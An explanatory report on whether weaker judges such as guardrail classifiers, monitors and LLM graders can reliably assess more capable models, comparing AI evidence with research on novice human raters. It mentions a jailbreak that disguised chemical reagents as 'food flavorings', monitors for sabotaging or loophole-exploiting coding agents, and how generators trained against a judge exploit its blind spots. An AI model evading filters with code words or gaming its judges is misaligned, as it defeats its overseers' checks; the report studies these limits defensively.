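# Can weaker classifiers reliably judge the outputs of far more capable models?

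## What it means for a weaker judge to be reliable

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, usually add a second model to help keep the output acceptable. This second model is typically smaller, and it reads the prompt, the reply or both and returns a verdict. Researchers also use one model to grade another's answers. A judge is any person or model that gives such a verdict on an output, and the generator is the person or model that produced it. The judge is often less capable than the generator, and it is not obvious how far to trust its verdicts.

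The usual reason for accepting a weaker judge is to save computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requests added 23.7% to computation, while their successor added roughly 1%. Most of the saving comes from a cascade, in which a judge that needs little computation reads everything and a better one reads only what the first flags. In one version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the better judge was a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and it guarded the much larger Claude Opus 4. A model about a third of Haiku's size screened the traffic first and passed on about 10% of it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip design that also surveys how leading laboratories screen traffic, finds the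 same general pattern across them.

The first judge in a cascade uses the least compute, but it limits what the whole system can catch. Any harmful exchange it misses never reaches the second judge, so the system misses at least as much as the first judge does. Cunningham's team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks. They accepted many mistaken flags because a flag at that stage only sends the exchange to the second judge for a closer look.

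The other reason to use a weaker judge is distrust of the stronger model. A company that suspects its strongest model might sabotage its work has reason to doubt that a second copy would catch it, because the fault that caused the sabotage may also lead the copy to overlook it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces one response to this problem to 2023 work by Greenblatt and colleagues, which combined trusted weak models, untrusted strong models, and expensive human review. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that OpenAI instead used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its strongest models at the time, to monitor its own coding agents.

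### Four kinds of judge

A guardrail classifier is a model, usually small, that labels prompts or responses as allowed or disallowed under a written policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a version with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that is meant to run on every request, and a 4-billion-parameter version for ambiguous or adversarial prompts.

A monitor reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and flags misbehaviour. One example is OpenAI's reviewer of coding sessions. OpenAI began to deploy such monitoring broadly with its later GPT-6 Astra model. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use monitors during training, evaluation and deployment.

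A verifier decides whether an answer is correct. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used models such as GPT-4o as verifiers, giving them a mathematics problem and a proposed solution but no answer key. Each verifier wrote out its own check and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

A general AI judge scores work against whatever criterion its instructions give. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers, each against a checklist of ten claims the answer should make.

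### What "weaker" can mean

Size, the plainest sense of "weaker", is a poor guide to how well a model judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared nine models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen3-32B had the lowest error rate (28.2%), ahead of GPT-4o (35.4%) and the many times larger DeepSeek-V3 (32.1%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on another dataset of the same kind, so the ranking by skill depended on the dataset.

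It is more useful to call a judge weaker when it is worse than the generator at the task itself. The capability gap between them is how much better the generator is at the task, on a stated measure. Zhou and colleagues had every model attempt the same problems 64 times each, which gives a pass rate for both the judge and the generator.

A judge can also be weak because it sees too little. Attackers got past Anthropic's earlier filters by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The reply alone looked harmless, but a judge that also read the prompt could work out the code. When Cunningham and colleagues moved to a classifier that reads both the prompt and the reply, serious breaches fell from about 19 to about 9 per million attack queries. The lower figure rests on only two breaches, and the new classifier was also larger than the output filter it replaced, so the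 extra information may not explain the whole drop.

A judge can have very few parameters and still use information that no outside reader of the text has. Anthropic's latest first-stage judge is a linear probe, little more than a weighted sum over the generator's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the generator computes anyway while it writes. Anthropic found that the probe and the external classifier each catch cases the other misses.

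Training on the relevant kind of output matters just as much. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to spot insecure code. The share of insecure samples it missed fell from 59% to zero, but the fine-tuned model missed 86% of the samples that exploited loopholes in how the task was scored.

### Counting a judge's errors

A judge that says yes or no can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and its false alarm rate is the share of good outputs it rejects or flags. In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether answers made the claims on a checklist. It marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present (its miss rate) and 0.1% of the present claims as missing (its false alarm rate). The two rates show that the judge was lenient, while its overall error rate of 4.72% doesn't show which kind of error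 it tended to make.

Judges that miss fewer bad outputs tend to raise more false alarms. Across the 22 models that Yang and colleagues tested as monitors, the correlation between the two rates was −0.54. Balanced accuracy combines both rates by averaging the share of good outputs accepted and the share of bad outputs caught. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

None of these figures gives the chance that a particular flag is right, because that chance also depends on how common bad outputs are. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them harmful, and the judge misses 10% of the harmful outputs and flags 2% of the harmless ones.

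| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge in the table has a balanced accuracy of 94%, but only 90 of its 288 flags (31%) are right. Its plain accuracy is 97.9%, lower than the 99% of a judge that never flags anything, so plain accuracy is close to useless for rare harms. If harmful outputs were ten times rarer, about 4% of the judge's flags would be right. The false alarm rate affects this share most. Anthropic's current system refused harmless queries at a rate of 0.05% in a month of real traffic. At that rate, the judge would raise about five false flags, and about 95% of its flags would be right if it still caught 90 of the 100 harmful outputs.

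Real misbehaviour can be much rarer than 1%. Tarre reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's coding agents, fewer than one in ten thousand. That figure excludes any misconduct the monitor missed. Similarly, anyone who reviews the table's 288 flags will find the 198 mistaken ones but not the ten misses, which are among the 9,712 accepted outputs that nobody has reason to check. Finding those misses requires ground truth, meaning labels established independently of the judge, for instance with an answer key, a test, a proof or a panel of experts.

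### Reliability and validity

When ground truth is missing, as it often is, evaluators commonly check whether judges agree with one another, or with themselves on another day. This measures reliability, the consistency with which judges score the same work. Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory from the social sciences to AI judges, explains that random error lowers reliability and systematic error lowers validity. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent but makes a systematic error, because length is a surface cue, an easily seen feature that often accompanies quality but is not the same thing.

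The usual measure of reliability for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation. When several judges score the same essays, the scores vary partly because the essays differ and partly because the judges disagree with each other or score inconsistently. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between the essays. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain*, a medical imaging study, uses a common set of bands: below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and above 0.9 is excellent.

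A constant offset between judges, such as one judge marking every essay a point lower than the rest, lowers one version of the intraclass correlation coefficient but not another. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend comparing the versions for this reason. An offset that all the judges share lowers neither version.

The coefficient also depends on the essays. If their quality has a variance of 4 and the judges' noise a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. If equally noisy judges score essays whose quality has a variance of only 1, it falls to 0.5. In a simulation by Zhu with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved a related coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. On the real answers, that coefficient was 0.522 with the judge's verdicts and 0.523 with flawless ones. *Diagnosing the Reliability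 of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable and a low value as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Zhu rightly objects that the value depends partly on the samples. This matters particularly for strong generators, since outputs that are all nearly equally good will make any judge look less reliable.

Reliability limits validity. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. If the errors in the judge's score are unrelated to those in the criterion (say, an expert's mark), the observed correlation equals the correlation between the true scores multiplied by √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the criterion). Since no correlation exceeds 1, the observed one cannot exceed that square root. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the limit is √0.56, or about 0.75, even if the judge and the expert measure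 exactly the same thing. But if the criterion comes from a model with the same blind spots as the judge, their errors are related, and the observed correlation can exceed the limit and be mistaken for validity.

A reliable judge should keep its verdict when only the wording changes, but it should also change its verdict when the difference matters. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading. Chen and colleagues tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, using pairs of edits. Some edits altered only the wording, while others altered the claim, for example from an improvement in one river basin to an improvement in all basins. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach. The judges kept their verdicts for 94.5% of the harmless edits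 but changed them for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Part of this gap arises because the judges were compared at cut-offs strict enough to keep verdicts stable at least 90% of the time. Still, a test of stability alone would have passed these judges despite the changes they missed.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Adding judges does not fix this if they tend to be wrong on the same items. Kohli compared nine models from seven developers with the majority label of 100 human annotators on each of 1,000 items. If the models had erred independently, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

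A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of effective votes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the judges count as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 count as 2.18, and adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise the total past 1/0.391, about 2.6. Some of the items were ambiguous even to people, so a model marked wrong had sometimes only sided with a human minority. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder case, in which ten open-weight judges counted as 3.51 independent ones on pairs of answers where the better one was known.

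### What human raters can stand in for

Examination boards faced these problems long before AI developers did. They hire large numbers of people, many of them not experts, to score work that the raters might not be able to produce themselves, so they must check whether the scores can be trusted. They check reliability and validity separately. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) examines an American school testing programme in which two raters independently scored 15% of the pupils' short written answers, as a check on consistency. As a check on accuracy, raters also unknowingly scored a set of answers, equal to 5% of the total, that experts had already scored. The 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to this second set, which differed from the expert scores by an average of 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Such evidence, including the work on novice essay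 raters, shows what a judge of modest skill can do with a clear rubric and training, and which faults it tends to overlook.

The analogy between human raters and model judges is loose in several places, and not all the differences favour the models. People tire and drift, whereas a fixed model does not. Raters on the evening shift landed 0.012 points further from the experts than those on the day shift, and individual accuracy varied from day to day. But examiners can dilute one rater's quirks by adding another, and this works less well with models because they learn from much of the same text. Kohli estimates that small panels of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models, though the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed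 only in their training seed, against an average of 0.24 between different models. A company that runs one guardrail classifier on all its traffic is in effect using a single rater, so whatever that classifier overlooks gets through every time. Developers can also train a generator against a judge's verdicts, over far more attempts than any pupil gets with one examiner, and this training rewards whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

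## How novices, experts and software score essays

Examination boards give essay raters a rubric that describes each score, along with benchmark essays that experts have picked to illustrate each one. *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols* (Wolfe, 2005) describes how raters use them. A rater reads the essay and forms a mental picture of it. The rater then compares this picture with their own understanding of the rubric, which comes partly from training and partly from their experience as a reader, writer and teacher, and chooses the score that fits best. Many raters then justify the score, for instance by naming the features that earned it or by comparing the essay with others.

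In practice these steps overlap. In a transcript that Wolfe reproduces, the rater complained about missing paragraphs before starting to read, although paragraphing was not in the rubric. Three sentences in, the rater noted a misspelled "conscience", which the rubric covered, and three sentences later compared the writer to a bratty nephew.

Wolfe and Kao (1996), in *Expert/Novice Differences in the Focus and Procedures Used by Essay Scorers*, recorded 36 scorers thinking aloud while scoring 24 essays, to find out how novices differ from experts. "Novice" has an unusual meaning here, because all 36 had trained on the rubric and had scored essays with it for two days, according to a later account by Wolfe that appears to cover the same sessions. Wolfe sorted them into three groups by how closely their scores matched those of a randomly chosen second rater. The average intraclass correlation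 was 0.74 in the lowest group, 0.80 in the middle group and 0.87 in the top group.

Raters in the top group mostly read to the end before they judged. On average, they announced a score too early 0.42 times over the whole task, compared with 6.33 times in the lowest group. The middle group did so most often, 8.33 times. Only 6% of the top group's evaluative comments interrupted the reading, compared with 24% in the lowest group. The top group also used the rubric's vocabulary more often than the lowest group (47% of comments compared with 34%).

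The groups differed much less in what they looked at. Spelling, punctuation and grammar accounted for 12% of the top group's comments and 13% of the lowest group's. The lowest group commented somewhat more on storytelling, 50% against 44%, but this result is weak because the study tested eight questions on groups of twelve. Wolfe and colleagues (1998), in *Cognitive Differences in Proficient and Nonproficient Essay Scorers*, agreed with Wolfe and Kao (1996) that there was little evidence linking a scorer's focus to proficiency.

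Wolfe and Kao, in *The Relationship between Scoring Procedures and Focus*, found that scorers were more likely to stop and start on essays that prompted comments about style and storytelling, and that they agreed less about those essays. Stop-and-start reading may therefore be partly a response to a difficult text, which weakens the case for telling raters to withhold judgement until the end.

True beginners pick up the rubric quickly. In *Learning To Rate Essays* (1994), six novices and five experienced scorers defined three of the rubric's score levels at two points in a scoring project. After three days of practice, the novices' definitions had begun to resemble the experienced scorers'.

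### Trained novices against experienced raters

Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, tested how well people could score essays after very little preparation. The 48 recruits came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and none had substantial grading experience. They scored 20 training essays from 1 to 6 and learned the correct score after each one. They earned three points for an exact match and one point for a score one away from correct, and needed 38 of a possible 60 points to pass. The session took 32 minutes on average, including less than five minutes on the rubric and other materials before scoring began.

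Eighteen of the 48 passed, and 14 of those 18 then scored 100 more essays on the same question without feedback. Attali compared the 14 with 16 raters who had been scoring such essays for at least nine months, and used the average of the 16 raters' scores as the correct score.

The newly trained raters did well, though not quite as well as the experienced ones, with a median correlation with the correct scores of 0.77 against 0.88. The comparison slightly favours the experienced raters, because each one's own score makes up a sixteenth of the average used as the correct score. Attali found no significant difference in how well the two groups' scores predicted the writers' marks on a second essay, or on a test of reading and verbal reasoning. The newly trained raters' scores also followed essay length, which a careless rater could simply reward, less closely than the experienced raters' did.

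Attali also divided the variation in scores by source. Differences between essays made up 62% of it among the newly trained raters and 64% among the experienced ones. These shares are the intraclass correlations for a single rater when constant offsets between raters count as error. Among the experienced raters, offsets made up more of the variation (10% against 5%) and unexplained scatter made up less (27% against 34%). Leaving out the offsets gives correlations of 62/(62 + 34), or 0.65, for the newly trained raters and 64/(64 + 27), or 0.70, for the experienced ones. An examination board can correct a severe rater by adding a constant but cannot correct scatter this way, so the experienced raters were somewhat better than the nearly equal shares of 62% and 64% suggest.

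The 14 were also a selected group. On the training essays, the median recruit earned 35 points and the median recruit who passed earned 42, while the median experienced rater earned 48. Attali's study shows that a half-hour test can find inexperienced people who score essays nearly as well as experts. This may not hold for the average novice, because the 30 recruits who failed scored no further essays.

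Researchers in England studied the same question because of a shortage of examiners. In *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?*, Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006) gave 57 people the normal two days of training for a national English test taken at age 14. Each then marked the same 98 pupils' papers. The average correlation with the chief marker's marks over the whole test was 0.89 for English graduates with no teaching experience, 0.91 for trainee teachers, and 0.92 for both teachers and experienced markers.

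The graduates fell behind mainly on the two Shakespeare tasks. Their correlation averaged 0.78 on the reading task, against 0.86 for experienced markers, and 0.74 on the writing task, against 0.80. They also varied more, with individual correlations on the Shakespeare writing task ranging from 0.53 to 0.84. On the general writing task, which carried more marks, the groups did not differ significantly.

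In *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, Meadows and Billington (2010) ran a larger comparison of 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates from other subjects, all marking GCSE English, an exam usually taken at 16. The groups were equally accurate overall. Examiners were more consistent than undergraduates, though some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. Some groups had trouble with particular questions, and a question's maximum mark did not predict where this would happen. This fits the Shakespeare results.

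Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, compared novices, experienced raters and team leaders on an English essay. According to the summary in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, the three groups had similar accuracy, which changed in similar ways over time, while individuals varied considerably from one time to another. By contrast, the examination board AQA concludes from its research, in *Inside assessment* (2019), that teaching experience, examining experience and level of education are among the characteristics that affect marking reliability. Both can be right if experience matters for some questions and not others, as the Shakespeare tasks suggest.

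Matching the experts is also a modest standard on extended writing. Royal-Dawson and Baird cite an earlier analysis in which 40% to 50% of candidates received a different grade when the correlation between markers was 0.90, and up to 15% did even when it was 0.98. In their own study, markers gave the same overall level as the chief marker 61% of the time and the same writing level only 50% of the time.

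### The answer matters more than the rater

In the American school testing programme described earlier, raters scored answers without knowing that experts had already scored them, which makes it possible to separate these influences. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* attributes 22% of the variation in scoring error to the particular answer, 3% to differences between raters, 3% to the test question and 1% to the rater's team. The remaining 71% was unexplained, and it includes any tendency of particular raters to misjudge particular answers. Raters' experience, level of education and current work as teachers had no measurable effect.

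The raters differed little partly because the programme had already removed the weakest. Every rater had a four-year degree and had passed a qualifying test by scoring at least 70% of a set of ten answers correctly. The study also covered only short answers, not essays, on a scale from 0 to 2, which leaves less room for disagreement.

Varied syntax, sophisticated vocabulary and close links between sentences, all of which a good writer might show, made answers harder to score. Precise wording and a wide range of words made them easier to score. Together with the type of task and the pupils' school grade, these text features explained only 13% of the variation between answers. In *Features of difficult-to-score essays*, Wolfe, Song and Jiao (2016) found that length and variety of vocabulary accounted for 25% of the differences in how easily raters matched the expert score. Short essays with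 varied vocabulary were the easiest.

*Examiner Background and the Effect on Marking Reliability* (Pinot de Moira, 2003) reported that the work of more able candidates is harder to mark. That finding matters for weaker models judging stronger ones, but most of the human evidence is only weakly relevant to that case. Graduates marked the work of 14-year-olds, and Attali's recruits, most of whom had a degree, scored college-level essays. These markers were inexperienced, but there is no sign that they wrote much worse than the people they judged. Ratings of surgeons and clinicians are a closer match, since many of those raters could not perform the task at all.

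### Where raters go wrong

Eckes analysed a test of German as a foreign language and found that raters differed strongly in severity, the tendency to score everything too low or too high. They were fairly consistent in their overall ratings but much less so in how they applied the separate criteria.

Eckes used a many-facet Rasch model, which treats severity as a quantity to estimate and subtract. If P(k) is the probability that a rater gives an examinee the score k, a common form of the model is:

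log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = examinee's ability − task difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for score k

The ability estimate then no longer depends on whether a severe or a lenient rater read the work. But the correction only works for faults that differ between raters. If every rater is equally lenient, the model cannot separate leniency from good writing.

Two other faults distort scores in ways that a constant adjustment cannot fix. A rater with central tendency stays near the middle of the scale, so excellent and poor work get similar scores. A halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one quality, such as handwriting or grammar, affects the scores for others, so scores on separate criteria no longer show which quality is lacking.

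Kim (2026) reviews earlier research in *Where Student Teachers Struggle* and reports that novices are more prone to halo effects and often focus on grammar and mechanics at the expense of argument. Wolfe's raters did not focus on mechanics in this way, but they had all trained on the rubric, so the habit may occur mainly in people without that training.

Kim's own experiment shows where near-beginners' scores differ from experts'. The 161 student teachers in Seoul had never assessed pupils' writing. They watched a 97-minute training video, then scored three argumentative essays by 14- and 15-year-olds, one weak, one middling and one strong. They gave each essay up to ten points on each of four criteria, and Kim compared their scores with those three experienced teachers had agreed on. The table gives the average size of the error, with the average direction in brackets. A plus sign means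 the student teachers scored too high.

| Criterion | Weak essay | Middling essay | Strong essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 3.34 (+3.12) | 1.91 (+1.80) | 1.44 (−0.98) |
| Organisation | 0.97 (+0.35) | 1.43 (+1.12) | 1.34 (+0.17) |
| Audience awareness | 1.59 (+0.47) | 1.75 (+0.88) | 1.86 (−1.63) |
| Language use | 1.14 (−0.39) | 2.04 (+1.75) | 1.21 (−0.32) |

The student teachers made the largest error by far on the weak essay's focus, meaning whether it keeps to a purpose and takes a clear position. They scored its focus more than three points too high and its language slightly too low. They noticed the bad language but largely missed that the essay lacked a clear point. Their written comments on this essay also leaned more towards visible errors. Only about 54% dealt with larger matters such as structure or argument, against 75% for the middling essay and 72% for the strong one.

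Kim describes the middling essay as the hardest to judge, because it mixes strengths and weaknesses. The average error over all four criteria supports this only weakly, at 1.78 points for the middling essay, 1.76 for the weak one and 1.46 for the strong one. The student teachers scored the weak essay 0.89 points too high per criterion and the strong one 0.69 points too low, which shrank the gap between them by about 1.6 points on a ten-point scale. That looks like central tendency plus some general leniency, since they also scored the middling essay 1.39 points too high. For a judge meant to catch bad work, scoring weak essays too high is the more serious error, because bad work then goes undetected.

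Kim had each student teacher write an argumentative essay, and the better writers were not reliably more accurate at scoring. This is some evidence that judging and producing are separate skills, at least among adults judging teenagers' work.

The study used only one essay per level, so an oddity of the weak essay could explain the large error on focus. The three experts' independent scores, given before they discussed the chosen essays, had an intraclass correlation of 0.71, so the reference scores are uncertain. Kim did not test practising teachers on the same three essays, and they might have made some of the same errors.

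### Software that scores essays

Essay-scoring software is a clearer example of a judge weaker than the writers it judges, because the classic programs cannot write essays. The first, Project Essay Grade, dates from 1966. Bennett and Ben-Simon explain in *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (2005) that it used about 30 measurable features, such as average sentence length and number of paragraphs. Its creator, Ellis Page, called these features "proxes", meaning stand-ins for the qualities a reader cares about.

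A later program, e-rater, comes from Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation. Its second version computed 12 features:

- the rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style
- the number and average length of "discourse units", such as a thesis or a supporting idea
- two measures of how closely the vocabulary resembles that of essays with known scores
- word repetition, word rarity and average word length
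- the total number of words.

To build a scoring model, developers first have people score up to several hundred essays on a question. The software computes the features *x*₁ to *x*₁₂ for each essay and predicts its score as a weighted sum:

predicted score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₁₂*x*₁₂

Regression then finds the weights *b* that minimize the squared differences between the predicted and human scores. The developers check the result on a second set of human-scored essays, and after that the software can score new ones alone. For e-rater, they set the weight for length by hand instead, at 30% of the total in this study, to keep length from having too much influence.

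Bennett and Ben-Simon wanted to know whether the fitted weights made sense to writing experts, so they asked two committees of five to divide 100 points among the same five groups of features before the committees learned how e-rater measured them. The table shows the results for one essay question given to American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14.

| Group of features | e-rater | Committee 1 | Committee 2 |
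|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 43 | 13 | 16 |
| Organisation and development | 14 | 37 | 36 |
| Topic-related vocabulary | 6 | 28 | 35 |
| Word complexity | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Essay length | 30 | 11 | 4 |

The two committees' weights were close to each other and far from the software's. Both committees gave most of their points to organisation and content, while nearly three-quarters of the weight in e-rater's model was on surface errors and length. After seeing e-rater's weights, the first committee's experts moved towards them and raised length to 19 points. The second committee, which never saw those weights, cut length to 2 points.

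Bennett and Ben-Simon then scored essays with the experts' weights in place of the fitted ones. The version with the second committee's weights agreed noticeably less with human raters. This may be because raters reward surface qualities more than experts think they should. Attali's results would fit that explanation, since experienced raters' scores followed length more closely than novices' did. Another possible explanation is that the average length of discourse units is a poor measure of organisation. The second committee gave it 23 points on the question in the table, where the fitted model gave it none, and this may have added more noise than information. The fitted weights are also hard to interpret individually. When two features overlap, regression may give nearly all the weight to one of them, so a low weight for vocabulary does not prove that content matters little to raters.

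### Why agreement does not prove validity

Software often agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. In a 1995 test of Project Essay Grade that Bennett and Ben-Simon cite, six human ratings correlated with each other at 0.65 on average, while the software correlated with each of them at 0.74. This comparison favors the software because random error in both people's scores lowers the correlation between them. Software gives the same essay the same score every time, so when it is compared with a person, only the person's scores contain random error.

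Classical test theory has a formula that corrects correlations for unreliable ratings. If the software's reliability is 1 and a single human rating's is 0.65, a correlation of 0.74 between them implies a correlation of 0.74/√0.65, or about 0.92, between the software's scores and the judgement that the raters share. That is high, but the shared judgement includes any bias the raters have in common. If they all favour long essays, a program that learns to favour long essays will agree with them more closely.

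Agreement can also depend on the kind of essay in the sample. Word count is a useful surface cue because pupils who write more in an examination often write better. It fails once writers can make essays longer without adding substance, for instance because they have learned how the software works. The published agreement figure would not reflect this failure, because it was measured on essays written before the change.

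Bennett and Ben-Simon call high agreement between scoring software and human raters desirable and perhaps necessary, but not sufficient. They found many studies that compared software with raters, fewer that compared its scores with outside measures such as course grades, and hardly any that examined how it reached its scores. Examination providers accept at least part of this argument. LanguageCert, which has published evidence on its own automated writing scorer, describes validation as building up over several complementary studies.

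The obvious way to exploit such a program is to submit a fluent but empty essay. It could be long and grammatical, with the right vocabulary for the topic and a recognisable thesis, supporting points and conclusion, even though the points do not support the thesis. None of e-rater's 12 features would detect that fault. The essay would score well on error rates and length, which carry 73% of the weight in the table, and probably on vocabulary and discourse units too. The program also had checks for some abnormal essays, such as ones that repeat the question, but that kind of check would not catch original nonsense. A human novice would be more likely to notice the fault, though Kim's student teachers also overlooked a lack of focus.

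Essays by language models would be hard to score this way even if the models had no intent to deceive. Current models make few grammatical errors and write to whatever length the user requests, so grammar and length would hardly vary between essays and could not separate good from bad, however heavily the software weighted them. The ranking would then depend on the remaining features, whose weights came from schoolchildren's essays, much as some safety classifiers learn from the outputs of older models. Scoring software built on language models can respond to meaning and so might do better. Developers would still need to test it on model-written essays with known faults, because agreement with people on pupils' essays would not show that it scores models' essays accurately.

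### Conditions that made weak raters good

People who score essays without a common standard agree very little. Attali describes a 1961 study in which 53 readers from several professions scored 300 essays on a nine-point scale without training. Every essay received at least five different scores, and 94% received at least seven. Among Attali's 14 newly trained raters, who used a six-point scale, no essay received more than three different scores, and those were always adjacent. The contrast is large, though the raters and scales differ too much for an exact comparison.

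The rubric alone probably does not explain how Attali's recruits performed, because they spent so little time reading it. They could also consult benchmark essays and, more importantly, were told the correct score after each training essay. Attali suggests that this feedback taught them where one score ends and the next begins. Kim's student teachers had a rubric and a video with worked examples, but they received no feedback on practice scores before they began, and their errors were often large. In an experiment by Weigle (1998) that Attali describes, eight inexperienced raters were less consistent than eight experienced ones before training, and differed more in severity. After training, the two groups were similar in both respects.

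Screening results predicted later accuracy even among people who had passed. The correlation between Attali's training points and later accuracy was 0.73 among the 14 who continued. The seven with the most points had a median correlation of 0.82 with the correct scores, against 0.74 for the other seven. In the American programme, raters who passed despite once missing by more than a point while qualifying were later 0.02 points less accurate on average. That effect is small, but the raters' experience and education did not predict accuracy.

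Screening, feedback and the American programme's continuing checks all need correct scores from someone else, and in these studies experts supplied them. A weak rater in such a system applies a standard that stronger judges have already set, to answers much like the ones those judges used to set it.

Good results may not carry over to other kinds of work. Attali's raters trained and worked on a single essay question, and Attali leaves open whether they would do as well on another. Software has a similar limit, since Bennett and Ben-Simon still needed 100 new essays on each new question for the vocabulary features when they used e-rater's existing models. The experienced raters in Attali's comparison also gave the top score only 2% of the time, so the evidence that trained novices can match experts comes almost entirely from essays that the experts scored lower.

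## How novices rate skilled performance

Medical ratings cover a wider range of cases than essay marking does, including laypeople scoring operations they could never perform. The tasks also differ in how much the rater has to infer. Almost anyone can see whether a seated child reaches a target. Deciding whether a team works well together takes some interpretation, and deciding whether a patient is deceitful takes much more.

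### Seeing a fault and interpreting it

*Differences between Novice and Expert Raters Assessing Trunk Control* (López-Ruiz, Estrada-Barranco and colleagues, 2023) studied a task that needs little inference. Two experts and two novices watched videos of 96 children and teenagers with cerebral palsy and scored how well they controlled their trunks while sitting, out of a maximum of 58 points. The novices were physiotherapists who had never worked with children. All four raters had two hours of training and could pause and replay the videos.

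The intraclass correlation was at least 0.93 between the experts and 0.72 to 0.82 between the novices. The typical error in a total score was 2.0 points for the experts and 4.2 for the novices. A child's score would therefore have to change by about 12 points for novice ratings to confirm a real change, and by about 6 points for expert ratings. One of the experts had never used the scale before, so experience with children may have mattered more than experience with the scale. But each group had only two raters, so one careless novice could have produced the whole difference.

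Experience made much less difference in a study of how patients walk. In *Reliability of videotaped observational gait analysis in patients with orthopedic impairments* (2005), Brunnekreef, van Uden and colleagues had ten raters watch videos of 30 patients and answer 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the knee straightened less than it should. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.40 among four students with no clinical experience of the task, 0.42 among four physiotherapists with more than ten years in the profession, and 0.54 between two experts who had designed the form. The students also agreed with the experts' joint ratings as closely as the physiotherapists did (0.49 and 0.48), even though the physiotherapists had taken a course taught by the experts.

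These questions need little interpretation, but the faults are small and hard to see, even in slow motion. Members of all three groups agreed fairly well with one another on whether the knee straightened as the leg swung forward (0.58 to 0.60). On whether the pelvis rotated too far, agreement was 0.58 among the experts, 0.33 among the students and 0.19 among the physiotherapists. Even the experts reached only 0.33 on whether the trunk leaned forward. When experts disagree this much, a novice's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence that the novice rates poorly.

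Surgery can be similarly hard to rate. *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment* reports an average agreement of only 0.49 among assessors who scored videos of rectal operations on a general skill scale. The scores still carried information, since experienced surgeons received ratings 35% higher than novice surgeons did.

Rating teamwork takes more interpretation than rating walking, but novice ratings still came fairly close to expert ratings. *Rating the quality of teamwork* (Freytag, Stroben and colleagues, 2019) studied seven teams of final-year medical students handling six simulated emergencies. An advanced medical student and an expert received the same training, then independently rated each team on 11 items. Their total scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.66, and they agreed in 75% of cases on which teams had the two highest and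 two lowest scores.

The novices gave higher ratings than the experts on 4 of the 11 items and on the overall rating, where they averaged 7.1 out of ten compared with the experts' 6.1. Whether the rater was a novice or an expert accounted for 11% of the variation in overall ratings, while differences between individual raters accounted for only 1%. The novices therefore shared much of their leniency, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed it. They were students rating other students, so the study provides little evidence about judging people far more skilled than oneself.

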